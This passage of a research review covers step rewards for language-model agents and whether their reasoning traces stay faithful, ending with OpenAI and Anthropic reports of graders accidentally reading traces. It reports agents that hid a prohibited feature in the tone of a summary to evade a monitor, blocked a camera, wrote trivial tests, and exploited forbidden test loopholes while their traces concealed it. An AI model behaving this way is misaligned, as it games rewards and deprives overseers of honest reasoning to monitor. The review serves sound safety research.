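The work closest to ordinary RLHF is a reward model for chat and mathematics. Standard reward models learn to score a finished response, and their scores halfway through are close to noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trains the score at every word to predict the final score. It keeps the usual Bradley-Terry loss and adds two penalties, one for differences between intermediate and final scores and one for jumps in score between neighbouring words. Each score then estimates the response's expected final score, and the change in score from one word to the next serves as $d_t$.

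When a response listed the first Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as the later numbers came out right. Given only the first half of each of two responses, the largest standard model picked the preferred response 60.1% of the time and Nikulkov's version 88.9%, with no loss of accuracy on complete responses. The method needs only preferences between complete responses. But on a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, an 8-billion-parameter version averaged 44.9 out of 100, compared with 78.3 for a much larger model trained on step labels. Nikulkov didn't test the method on agents.

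As Nikulkov points out, such a score measures the expected result of continuing, so it has the same limit as the automatic step labels in mathematics.

### Step rewards from the agent's own model

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid training a separate reward model by computing step scores from the probabilities, activations or attention of the agent's model.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, start from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning and compare its probabilities with those of the model it started from. Their score, called the progress advantage, is

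$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

An advantage is the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the average for that situation. Its log-ratio formula resembles DPO's formula for the reward. When observations are partly random, the log ratio no longer equals the reward, because the reward formula gains terms for the value of the current situation and the expected value of the next one. But Oh and colleagues prove that the ratio still equals the advantage if the trained model is optimal under the KL-penalised objective.

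That condition never holds exactly. Many current algorithms also have no KL penalty and only limit the size of each update. Oh and colleagues extend the theory to these algorithms by assuming that the final model stays very close to the original, but hundreds of small updates can add up to a large change. The score also reflects the flaws of the original reward, so if the earlier training rewarded tidy comparisons, writing one will count as progress.

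The empirical results are better than these caveats suggest. Oh and colleagues used the score on five benchmarks and four model families to choose the best of eight attempts, predict failures and locate the step that caused a failure. It generally beat measures of the model's confidence and reward models trained for the purpose. But they chose the best way of combining word scores separately for each task, which probably inflates the results somewhat. They used the scores only to evaluate finished models, so the effect of training an agent on them is unknown.

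*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on step scores. The work began with probes that predict from activations whether a step is correct. These worked well when all the earlier steps were correct, but not after a mistake. If an agent has misread a laptop's memory as 16 GB, for example, going to the checkout fits what it has written, while reopening the product page contradicts it. In tests of this kind, probes on the model's hidden states performed at or below chance, because they gave higher scores to steps that fit the mistake than to steps that repaired it. An agent trained on those scores would learn not to correct itself.

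Probes on attention patterns held up better, so PAIR combines the two:

$$s_{\text{hidden}} = \sigma(w_1^\top h + b_1), \qquad s_{\text{final}} = \sigma\big(w_2^\top [\mathbf{a};\, s_{\text{hidden}}] + b_2\big)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the step, and $\mathbf{a}$ contains statistics such as how much attention goes to earlier text. The weights come from labelled examples of correct and incorrect steps, including trajectories in which GPT-4o mini inserted an error. Kim and colleagues then compared each step's score with the average of the earlier ones and used the result as a reward in GRPO.

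| Reward | GTA, success | ToolBench, success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Model judge at each step | 23.9% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 24.9% | 45.0% |

Both benchmarks test agents that use software tools. Results varied by 2.5 to 5.5 points between random seeds, and PAIR's lead over the model judge on GTA is well within that variation. PAIR's main advantage there is that it needs less computation, because it reuses activations the agent has already computed. The probe may also become less accurate as training changes the model whose activations it reads, much as FRIT's faithfulness labels go out of date.

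The attention step reward (AttnSR) described in *ATTNSR* uses the final outcome to decide how much reward to add and the agent's attention to decide where. It starts at the last step, finds the earlier steps that the model attended to, then the steps that those attended to, and so on. An earlier step $k$ receives

$$s_k = \beta\, C\, (R - \bar{R})\, p_k$$

where $R$ is the outcome, $\bar{R}$ a running average of outcomes, $C$ the method's confidence in the attention pattern and $p_k$ the step's share. With $\beta = 0.25$, $C = 0.5$ and an average outcome of 0.6, a successful run has 0.05 points to distribute and a failed run has −0.075. If a failed laptop search relied on one accurate price list, the price list may take most of the blame.

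On ALFWorld, AttnSR raised PPO's success rate from 91.2% to 97.1%, cutting failures from 24 tasks to 8. A control that gave later steps larger rewards reached 92.3%. The gain on ScienceWorld was small, from 28.6% to 30.9%, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Performance on WebShop did not clearly change. Each result comes from one training run. Attention is also only a rough guide to influence.

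### Feedback from live use

An agent in use receives feedback after nearly every step, because each action produces a reply from the user or a result from a tool. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that continuously trains the agent on this feedback. A model judge votes several times on whether an action was good, bad or neutral, based on the action and what happened next. For example, if a user asks the same question again, the judge may infer that the first answer failed.

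Some replies also explain what to change, such as "you should have checked the file first". The judge condenses these into a hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt, checks which words the same model would have favoured with it, and trains the agent to favour those words without the hint. This gives much more detailed feedback than a score, but only when the reply contains a useful correction.

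Wang and colleagues tested this with three users who had different preferences. A student wanted homework help that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. When all three shared one model, it learned their preferences in 10.3 sessions on average. Training on the scores alone took 14.1 sessions, and a system that stored preferences in memory took 14.5. With a separate model for each user, training took 15.0 sessions and the memory system took 15.1.

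However, a language model played all three users, and their preferences concerned easily visible features like bold text, length and warm phrases. A real user whose agent has just bought a laptop with 8 GB of memory may well write "thanks" without noticing the memory size, and the judge will count the purchase as good.

For agents working with tools, the system adds the judge's step score to a checked outcome:

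$$r_t = o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_{t,i}$$

where $o$ is the outcome and $r_{t,i}$ is the judge's $i$-th vote on step $t$. This raised the success rate from 19% to 25% on mathematics problems with tools, and from 31% to 33% on tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface. Wang and colleagues measured the second result on tasks that the agent had also trained on.

The methods so far differ mainly in where their information comes from:

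| Method | What receives a score | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, DMPO | whole trajectories | checked outcome |
| IPR | trajectories and continuations | checked outcome and repeated completions |
| Agentic-DPO | single actions | an expert's choice |
| AgentPRM | steps | estimated chance of success |
| SWEET-RL | turns | evaluator with extra information |
| Progress advantage | words, combined into steps | the reward used in earlier training |
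| PAIR | steps | labelled steps, read from activations |
| AttnSR | steps | checked outcome, divided by attention |
| OpenClaw-RL | steps | model judge that reads the next reply or result |

None of these methods relies on people to compare an agent's trajectories. Most still use the mathematics of preferences, but a program or a model does the judging, so they aren't RLHF in the strict sense. This makes long tasks practical and avoids some human errors, but it also means nobody has checked whether the steps would look sensible to a person.

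### Approving a step before knowing how it turns out

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed *MONA* to make an agent learn only plans that a judge understands well enough to approve in advance. This approach is almost the opposite of estimating a step's chance of success.

Their concern is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a combination of steps that nobody wanted. A shopping agent might begin by writing a vague checklist for a good purchase and end by buying any laptop that satisfies it. Each step may look acceptable to a judge, but together they defeat the check. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because reward from the end of the task also reinforces the steps that made it possible. At each step, the agent learns to maximise

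$$r_t + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j\right]$$

MONA removes the second term and adds the judge's approval $r^A_t$ to the immediate reward $r^I_t$:

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

The judge must now consider a step's likely future effects, but its approval must not depend on what actually happened after the step. The vague checklist would then be rewarded only for how good the judge thinks it is as a checklist, with no extra reward for the easy purchase it allows.

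Farquhar and colleagues formalise this with a theorem about incentives. An ordinary agent can benefit from influencing every later state and reward, but a MONA agent only from influencing its current state, immediate reward and approval. Training therefore gives the MONA agent no incentive to set up a trick for later, even if it knows how, though it still has an incentive to mislead the judge about the current step.

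The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same step rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning could pass later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the programming environment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a problem and then code that had to pass them. A model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

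The loan environment is closer to the problem of unfaithful traces. The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent stopped triggering the monitor but still scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality.

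It had hidden the information in the tone of its summary. When the applicant was a Welsh teacher and the correct decision was to accept her, the summary described her debt ratio as very low. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned about her extremely thin margin. Both summaries would look reasonable to a reader. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this with an intervention test that changed only the nationality in the application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

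The monitor contributed surprisingly little to this result. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, yet the ordinary agent still encoded nationality instead of stating it. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. Hidden reasoning can therefore develop without a penalty for stating that reasoning openly.

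The third environment is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent trained to maximize long-term reward learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended. When the judge's estimates were noisy, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well, but a moderate horizon could still work without leading it to block the camera.

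Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the judge's approval in the loan task with an estimate based on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the agent received the resulting score as approval. The agent soon learned to put the nationality back into the tone of the summary, where the frozen copy picked it up. IPR's repeated completions and process reward models trained on eventual success estimate a step's value in much the same way. They may solve the credit-assignment problem and still reward a trick, since a step that sets up a successful trick does raise the chance of a high score. Agentic-DPO comes closer to MONA's condition, because its signal is an expert's choice and doesn't depend on what the agent's own action led to.

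MONA's agents can't learn a good strategy that the judge doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. The judge's mistaken approvals also persist, because outcomes can't correct them. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which better monitoring is probably enough. They see it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer follow.

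It also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. The programming agent could still write code that hard-codes the answers its tests expect. An agent could also give a convincing but unfaithful reason for its next action. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent explain an action before the judge decides, but warn that this makes such single-step tricks more likely. They advise making each step as large as the judge can still assess accurately.

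### Do agents learn to plan?

Most of these methods reward a plan only based on what happens later. In ETO, a plan written at the start of a trajectory gets the same credit as every click that follows. DMPO gives the plan more credit because it comes early, and AttnSR gives it more if later steps attend to it, but neither assesses the plan's quality. If the shopping agent writes a careful seven-step plan, ignores it and succeeds, both DMPO and AttnSR can reinforce the plan.

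MONA is the clearest exception, because a judge could approve a plan before anyone knows whether it works. But Farquhar and colleagues' language-model experiments had only two steps, and the judge assessed narrow matters such as whether a test was valid. The experiments show that a judge's foresight can replace reward from later outcomes, but they don't show that it teaches an agent to plan a long task.

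Better planning should let an agent finish with fewer wasted steps, but the evidence is mixed. Song and colleagues found that ETO earned more reward in fewer steps on ScienceWorld. AttnSR also shortened ScienceWorld runs, from 11.1 to 7.4 steps on tasks that both it and PPO solved. But solved tasks took slightly longer with AttnSR on ALFWorld, and about one step more on WebShop. The average ALFWorld run was still shorter, mainly because fewer long runs ended in failure.

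There is even less evidence on whether the gains hold for tasks longer than those in training. ETO's tests of new variations changed the content of a task, such as boiling lead instead of water, and Song and colleagues left out two types of ScienceWorld task because their trajectories were too long. PAIR's trajectories had at most 8 turns. Wang and colleagues limited their agents to 10 to 30 steps in the three environments for which they give a limit. Kim and colleagues applied a trained reward to a different kind of task, multi-step questions about facts, and it ranked first of 16 methods. However, that test changed the subject of the tasks rather than their length.

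Failed ALFWorld runs lasted more than 100 steps on average, so the agents were wandering around without finishing, not stopping at one fatal error. Their behaviour therefore doesn't fit a model in which mistakes are independent and any one of them ends the run. Under that model, if ALFWorld runs took 15 steps, AttnSR's improvement from 91.2% to 97.1% would become an improvement from about 16% to 56% at 300 steps.

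Step scores may also become less accurate as tasks get longer. When Kim and colleagues placed an error immediately before the step to be judged, probes on hidden states were about 85 to 90% accurate on ToolBench. When the error was seven or more turns back, accuracy fell to 60 to 68%. PAIR stayed near 80%, but no one has tested it at a distance of 70 turns. Long tasks contain many early errors that later steps build on, so a step reward would have to remain accurate when the error is far back.

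A good score on longer tasks might not show that an agent plans better either. Chen and colleagues warn that the step signals used to train long-horizon agents and those used to evaluate them can share assumptions about what counts as progress. If every extra shop page counts as progress in both, an agent that keeps opening pages will look like a better planner, whether or not it buys a better laptop.

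## Whether rewarded agents act on the reasons they state

None of the step rewards for long tasks checks whether an agent's stated reasons led to its actions. Rewards that do check this have worked on single questions, but mainly for the kind of influence used in training. *Why2Speak* applied such a reward to an agent that must choose between acting and doing nothing.

### Speak or stay silent

The agent follows a conversation among several people and decides whether to speak now or stay silent. The data contain about 16,000 synthetic conversations with about 173,000 decision points. Each scenario has a gap an assistant could fill, such as a wrong fact or an undefined term, but only about 13% of the decision points call for speaking.

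The main model, Qwen3-8B, can decide with or without writing a trace first. The researchers trained the version with a trace using GRPO and two different rewards. One paid 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The other added a bonus for depending on the trace:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the decision changes when a program removes all or part of the trace, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision therefore earns 1.3 if it depends on the trace in this sense and 1 if it doesn't.

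The main score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for speaking and for staying silent, so the rare action counts as much as the common one. These are the results on 400 test moments:

| Policy | Macro-F1 | Spoke when silence was right | Stayed silent when speaking was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no trace | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Base model, with trace | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
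| Accuracy reward, with trace | 0.520 | 32.9% | 39.5% |
| Faithfulness reward, with trace | 0.549 | 25.4% | 47.4% |
| Direct classifier, no trace | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |

Based on the error rates, only 38 of the 400 moments called for speaking. An agent that never spoke would score about 0.475, so 0.536 is a modest result. The faithfulness reward's advantage over the base model amounts to four more useful remarks and eight more unwanted ones. This difference is within the variation between training runs. A second version of the reward, which cut the trace halfway instead of removing it, scored 0.500.

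The direct classifier was trained on the correct decisions alone. It missed only 3 of the 38 chances to speak, but it produces no reasoning to inspect. When the researchers made it write a trace anyway, its score fell to 0.367. They also fine-tuned the model on its own traces that had led to a correct decision. The model kept writing traces but scored 0.455 at best, probably because these examples contained nothing it couldn't already do.

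### Why the bonus didn't help

One explanation is that GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. If the agent picks the right action only 2% of the time at some point in a conversation, all eight attempts in a group will be wrong 85% of the time, so the agent usually gets no signal where it most needs correction. In the original runs, about 15 of every 16 groups had no variation in reward.

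Uninformative groups can't be the whole explanation for why performance levelled off. The researchers reduced them to about 3 in 16 by making sampling more random, doubling the group size and training for longer, but performance still levelled off in the same range. They tracked it on only 60 moments, though, so they could have missed a modest gain.

The other explanation is the loophole mentioned earlier, that an agent can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a trace. Cutting the base model's trace in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the trace with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without a trace, the model speaks almost every time, and disrupting the trace pushes it toward that behaviour. The first half of the real trace prevented some of this shift, and the researchers take the difference of 12.6 percentage points as their estimate of how much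 the content matters.

The bonus tends to lower that estimate, because it rewards the agent when cutting the trace changes the decision, and the estimate subtracts those changes from the changes caused by filler. An agent that receives more of the bonus will therefore look less dependent on the content, unless filler also changes its decisions more often.

The version that removed the whole trace has another problem. Without a trace, the base model nearly always speaks, so a correct decision to stay silent nearly always earns 1.3, while a correct decision to speak nearly always earns 1. At least early in training, the bonus in effect rewards silence.

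The estimated effect of content was −7.0, +4.6 and +11.0 points in the three runs with the accuracy reward, and +6.3, +8.0 and +11.0 in the three with the faithfulness reward. The averages, 2.9 and 8.4, are about one standard error apart, and both are below the base model's 12.6. With only one run per reward, either reward could have appeared to produce the larger effect.

The base model's trace does seem to influence its decision. Probes trained on the model's activations were barely better than the conversation's text alone at predicting the decision until three quarters of the way through the trace, but were almost perfect by the end. In the direct classifier, a probe could predict the decision before the model had written anything. The base model's late rise is weaker evidence of the trace's influence because the trace may already state the decision by then.

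The share of the model's stated reasons that matched the gap in the conversation also rose after training, from 37.8% in the base model to 42.5% with the accuracy reward and 47.4% with the faithfulness reward. A judge reading these traces might well prefer them, but they did not influence the decision measurably more than the base model's did. The categories are hard to apply, since two human annotators agreed on only 38% of traces.

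These results come from one task and synthetic conversations, and the reinforcement learning used only the 8-billion-parameter model. Before training, larger models from two families also needed a trace to make usable decisions. The agent makes each decision separately, so the experiment can't show how one badly reasoned action affects later ones.

### Traces in agents rewarded for success

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that act over several turns in four environments: a choice between two options with uncertain payoffs (Bandit), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), a walk across slippery ice (Frozen Lake) and a simulated shop (WebShop). Most of the agents were models with 0.5 billion parameters, and they had up to five turns. The reward depended on the task's result, with a small penalty for writing in the wrong format.

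The average reasoning trace in Sokoban shrank from 307 tokens to 105 after 100 training steps and to 90 after 200. In Bandit, it shrank from 66 to 18. It shrank less, from 69 to 31, in a version of Bandit whose payoffs contradicted the options' names, so the obvious guess was wrong.

A shorter trace isn't necessarily less faithful, because the agents may have just dropped text that didn't help. Bandit agents trained with a trace succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 81% for agents without one, and they also did better when the payoffs were reversed. In Sokoban the two kinds of agent were nearly equal, at 21.5% and 20.7%. When the puzzle used unfamiliar symbols, the agents without a trace did better, at 26.2% against 18.8%.

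More worryingly, some traces described a situation that didn't match the environment and still earned high rewards. The outcome reward was the same for these traces as for accurate reasoning that led to the same moves. *RAGEN* concludes that agents need rewards that take the reasoning into account, but the only one it tests is the format penalty.

Its successor, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), looked for "template collapse", a failure that trace length doesn't reveal. The wording of a trace still varies, but it no longer depends on the situation. For example, a shopping agent might have ten ways to write that it will weigh the options and choose the best value, and use all ten for laptops, kettles and tents. The main model had 3 billion parameters, and the environments added mathematics, search and programming to the earlier games and shop.

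The usual measure of variety, entropy, misses this. If $X$ is the situation and $Z$ the trace, the total variety of traces has two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The last term is the variety within one situation, which is high for the agent with ten stock phrases. The first term is the mutual information between situation and trace, which is zero for that agent. To estimate it, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each trace in every situation in the batch. If the traces are informative, most will have the highest probability in their own situation. With templates, the program would identify the right situation only by chance, or 1.6% of the time in a batch of 64.

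During training, mutual information fell before success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the mutual information measure had a 0.39 correlation with success, while entropy's correlation was slightly negative.

*RAGEN-2* explains the collapse with the same weakness in group rewards that affected the conversation agent. For a situation $x$, the part of the update that comes from the task has a limit:

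$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $C$ a constant. With identical rewards this part is zero, but the KL penalty and a term that encourages variety remain, and they don't depend on whether the trace suits the situation. Many updates of this kind can wear away the differences between traces.

The proposed remedy is to train only on situations where the attempts earned different rewards. With PPO, this raised the peak success rate in Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. It improved the average across four tasks for every algorithm and model tried, although GRPO's score on Frozen Lake fell by 3 points.

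An agent can get better at a task while its traces become more generic, which complicates the link between success and informative traces. When the researchers kept every situation but trained only on the best and worst attempts in each, success in Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A high information score also doesn't prove that a trace is faithful. The shopping agent that accurately compares five shops and then ignores the comparison would score well, because its trace fits the shops it visited.

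### How a KL penalty can hide a reason

The KL penalty can also separate a trace from the action that follows it. The penalty covers everything the model writes, so it splits into a cost for an unusual trace $z$ and a cost for an unusual action $a$ after that trace:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

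The first term influences the trace even if no judge reads it. Suppose that in 1 of 1,000 runs, the starting model writes that it will take the first listing without checking, and then buys it. In 20 of 1,000 runs, it writes a normal comparison and buys the first listing regardless. Training rewards both kinds of run equally. In the closed form for the best policy, each probability is multiplied by the same factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so the trained agent still writes the comparison 20 times as often as it writes that it won't check. If the starting model rarely writes that it is taking a shortcut, the penalty helps keep such statements rare.

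In experiments from 2026, researchers trained two open models with 32 billion parameters on programming problems that were nearly always too hard for them. The tests had known loopholes, which the prompt described and prohibited. The models got a reward for passing the tests and learned to use the loopholes anyway. One model's reasoning traces mostly disclosed this when it was trained without a KL penalty, but consistently omitted it in three runs with the penalty, each with a different seed. The other model often hid its use of the loopholes even without the penalty, and did so almost every time with it. The penalty made up only about 2 to 3% of the total loss.

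The explanation they favour has two conditions. The model must be able to find the shortcut without writing about it, so that describing it in the trace doesn't increase the reward, and a penalty must push the trace back toward its original style. If the model had to write about the shortcut to find it, traces that describe it would get more reward, possibly enough to outweigh the penalty. This fits the earlier evidence that traces are more informative on hard tasks, but the experiments didn't vary how hard the shortcut was to find, so the first condition is still largely a hypothesis.

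Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the share of unfaithful traces. Adding a small penalty for traces that a model judge found unfaithful made the model's traces faithful, although the same judge measured the result. Neither change was meant to stop the model from using the loopholes. The models with faithful traces behaved worse on separate tests of misalignment, possibly because writing out the bad behaviour made them generalise from it.

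These results matter for RLHF because its standard objective includes the same penalty, and DPO builds it into the loss. Even if a developer hides the traces from the judges, the penalty can still train the model to keep them looking ordinary. Dropping the penalty has drawbacks, because the penalty keeps the model close to text on which the reward model is reliable and helps keep traces legible. Penalising only the answer looks like a sensible compromise to test, but these experiments used a few fixed loopholes and rewards from automatic tests. Nobody has yet shown the same effect with human preferences on an ordinary agent task.

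### From a stated plan to an action

Other studies from 2026 examine whether agents do what they say they will do. This is easier to check than faithfulness, because the record contains both the statement and the action.

When making single decisions, rewarded agents mostly act on the reasons they state. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), models played poker and stated each decision on a separate line before acting. The action contradicted the stated decision in only 0.7 to 1.8% of cases. When a simple program instead guessed the decision from the free text of the trace, it reported contradictions in 22 to 26% of cases for two of the models, mostly because it mistook options the model had mentioned and rejected for its decision. A developer who used that program to label preferences would mark down many consistent traces.

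The steps before the decision were less reliable. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed 16.7% to justify staying in. It wrote down a rule to raise when the difference was more than 5 points, then decided to call because its hand was only of "marginal strength". A third of the errors Wang could interpret were of this kind, and nearly all were too cautious. When the model was instructed to apply the rule mechanically, they fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. They made up only 8% of the errors for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Caution may have been the real reason for the call, in which case the trace was more faithful than the departure from the rule suggests.

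Agents follow longer plans less often. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote a plan and then worked through the task in an ordinary agent loop. A program checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Between 12 and 45% of runs passed on household tasks, software repair and the web-navigation benchmark Mind2Web, depending on the model and benchmark. On WebArena, the other set of web tasks, 42 to 68% passed. Qwen3.6 followed 36.5% of its four- and five-step plans on the household tasks but only 9.5% of those with six or seven steps. The exact figures are uncertain because the program agreed only modestly with two human checkers, who agreed with each other no better.

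The next experiments built the plan's structure into the harness, which handed out the steps to the agent. With DeepSeek-V4, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 84% when the harness divided the task into subgoals. It reached 92% when the harness tried several plans and kept the best attempt, though this method also allows more tries. With a fixed plan that the agent couldn't revise, success was only 56%. Following a plan therefore isn't good in itself, and a reward for doing so could penalize an agent for sensibly revising its plan.

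On the household tasks, a model judge's score for a plan barely predicted whether the run would succeed, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.18. DeepSeek's plans in the ordinary loop averaged 2.84 out of 3, among the highest scores, but its runs had the lowest success rate. Preference training on such scores would probably produce higher-scoring plans but not more successful agents.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found that an agent can follow its instructions and still fail because it understands the situation differently from the model that gave them. In their setup, one model sets subgoals and another carries them out, and both report what they see in a fixed format. The reports contradicted each other at least once in 85% of the failed runs analysed, while the second model departed from its subgoal in 31%. Long runs give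 the models many chances to disagree, so some contradictions are likely in successful runs too. But for one pair of GPT models, providing the true state cut disagreements from 61.9% to 7.3% of handovers and raised success from 47% to 84%. This suggests that the models' mistakes about the situation cause failures.

Li and colleagues' remedy, which doesn't need the true state, uses a program to point out the contradictions, and the two models discuss them before acting. This raised success on a set of grid puzzles from 38.6% to 54.4%. They also fine-tuned smaller models on exchanges that were consistent or ended in agreement. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 39.7% on the same puzzles, ahead of every other training method in the comparison. This is the clearest gain from training in these studies, but it came from imitating selected examples rather than from preference feedback.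 The selection checks only that the two models agree, so it can keep an exchange in which both have misread the same square.

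## What developers report from training on reasoning

Most of the training experiments so far used fairly small open models on tasks that researchers designed for the experiments. Developers of the largest models say much less about their own training runs. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had accidentally let models' reasoning traces influence the reward. These disclosures are among the few public sources on what happens when a frontier model's reasoning enters its training signal.

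### Graders that could read the traces

OpenAI published its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, in May 2026. OpenAI's reinforcement learning relies partly on graders, language models that read a transcript and produce a score that counts toward the reward. The company tries to keep reasoning traces away from the graders, but some graders received them in several recent training runs. OpenAI discovered this when it built an automatic system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training. The news post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4.

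OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft. According to the resulting assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories went to the affected grader. It is unclear whether this is a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or only of one part.

OpenAI first checked whether the traces had changed the grader's scores. Graders with and without access to the traces agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.

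It then looked for an effect on monitorability, meaning how well an observer can identify properties of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The measure comes from an earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring monitorability*. A second model reads the traces and looks for a given property. The score is the share of cases with the property that this monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. A trace can score well without being fully faithful. If a shopping agent writes that it will take the sponsored listing, and then invents a reason for liking the laptop's colour, a monitor can still identify how it chose.

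The monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training and again found no effect on the score. It didn't rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The evidence for that model is weaker because its score might have risen without the exposure.

In separate experiments, OpenAI put varying amounts of pressure on reasoning traces and found no change in the properties it checked, such as how confident the traces sounded, even though all but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model.

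### Why some concern remained

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the exposure probably did little damage. The reviewer estimated, as a personal judgement rather than a calculation, that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect, which was a reasonable fear beforehand, but not smaller or rarer ones.

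Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model's trace mentions a wish to gain power, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 trajectories in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The model might learn to leave out such remarks, and an average over ordinary test cases would barely change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

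Monitoring might still work in this scenario, because the trace would probably reveal a harmful action when the model attempted one. But the developer would lose an early sign that the model had bad aims. According to the review, there is perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure suppressed this general kind of evidence, and the effect could spread to later models trained on this one's outputs.

The comparison of graders has a related weakness. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so the test wouldn't detect it if seeing the trace changed another 1% of the scores. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case up to 1.5 billion tokens (1% of 1.5%) would have been affected. That may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI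 knows the real amount but treats it as commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's separate experiments partly answer this objection because they directly tested larger numbers of affected samples. According to the review, they are compelling for the properties they measured. However, there is no reason to expect training to change a model's tone of confidence, which appears in nearly every trace, at the same speed as remarks about its aims, which may appear in one trace in a thousand. Repeating the experiments with a rare kind of remark would be a better test.

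### A small dose and a deliberate one

OpenAI's result doesn't support rewarding traces on purpose, mainly because the pressure on the traces was so small. Redwood Research assumes that pressure adds up in proportion to the trace's share of the spread in rewards, so a hundred attempts in which the trace accounts for 1% of the spread change the traces about as much as one attempt in which it accounts for all of it. Under that assumption, if the trace accounted for 1% of the spread in the affected 1.5% of trajectories, deliberately making it account for half of the spread in every trajectory would make the pressure about 3,300 times as strong.

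A deliberate reward for neat comparisons would also apply more consistent pressure than the accidental graders did. Presumably nobody had told those graders what a good trace looks like, so one might have liked a remark that another disliked. In the earlier calculation, the consistent pressure of a taste shared by 70% of judges made unfaithful traces the majority.

OpenAI was also asking whether the accidental exposure had made traces worse. Since the exposure apparently changed nothing, it gives no evidence for or against the idea that training on faithfulness tests can make traces better.

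### Anthropic's exposures

Anthropic has had several such accidents, at least one of them with a larger dose. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects three from the company's own reports:

| Models | Exposure of traces | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes | technical error |
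| Opus 4.6 | under 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training | an earlier technical error |
| Opus 4 | share not given | unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |

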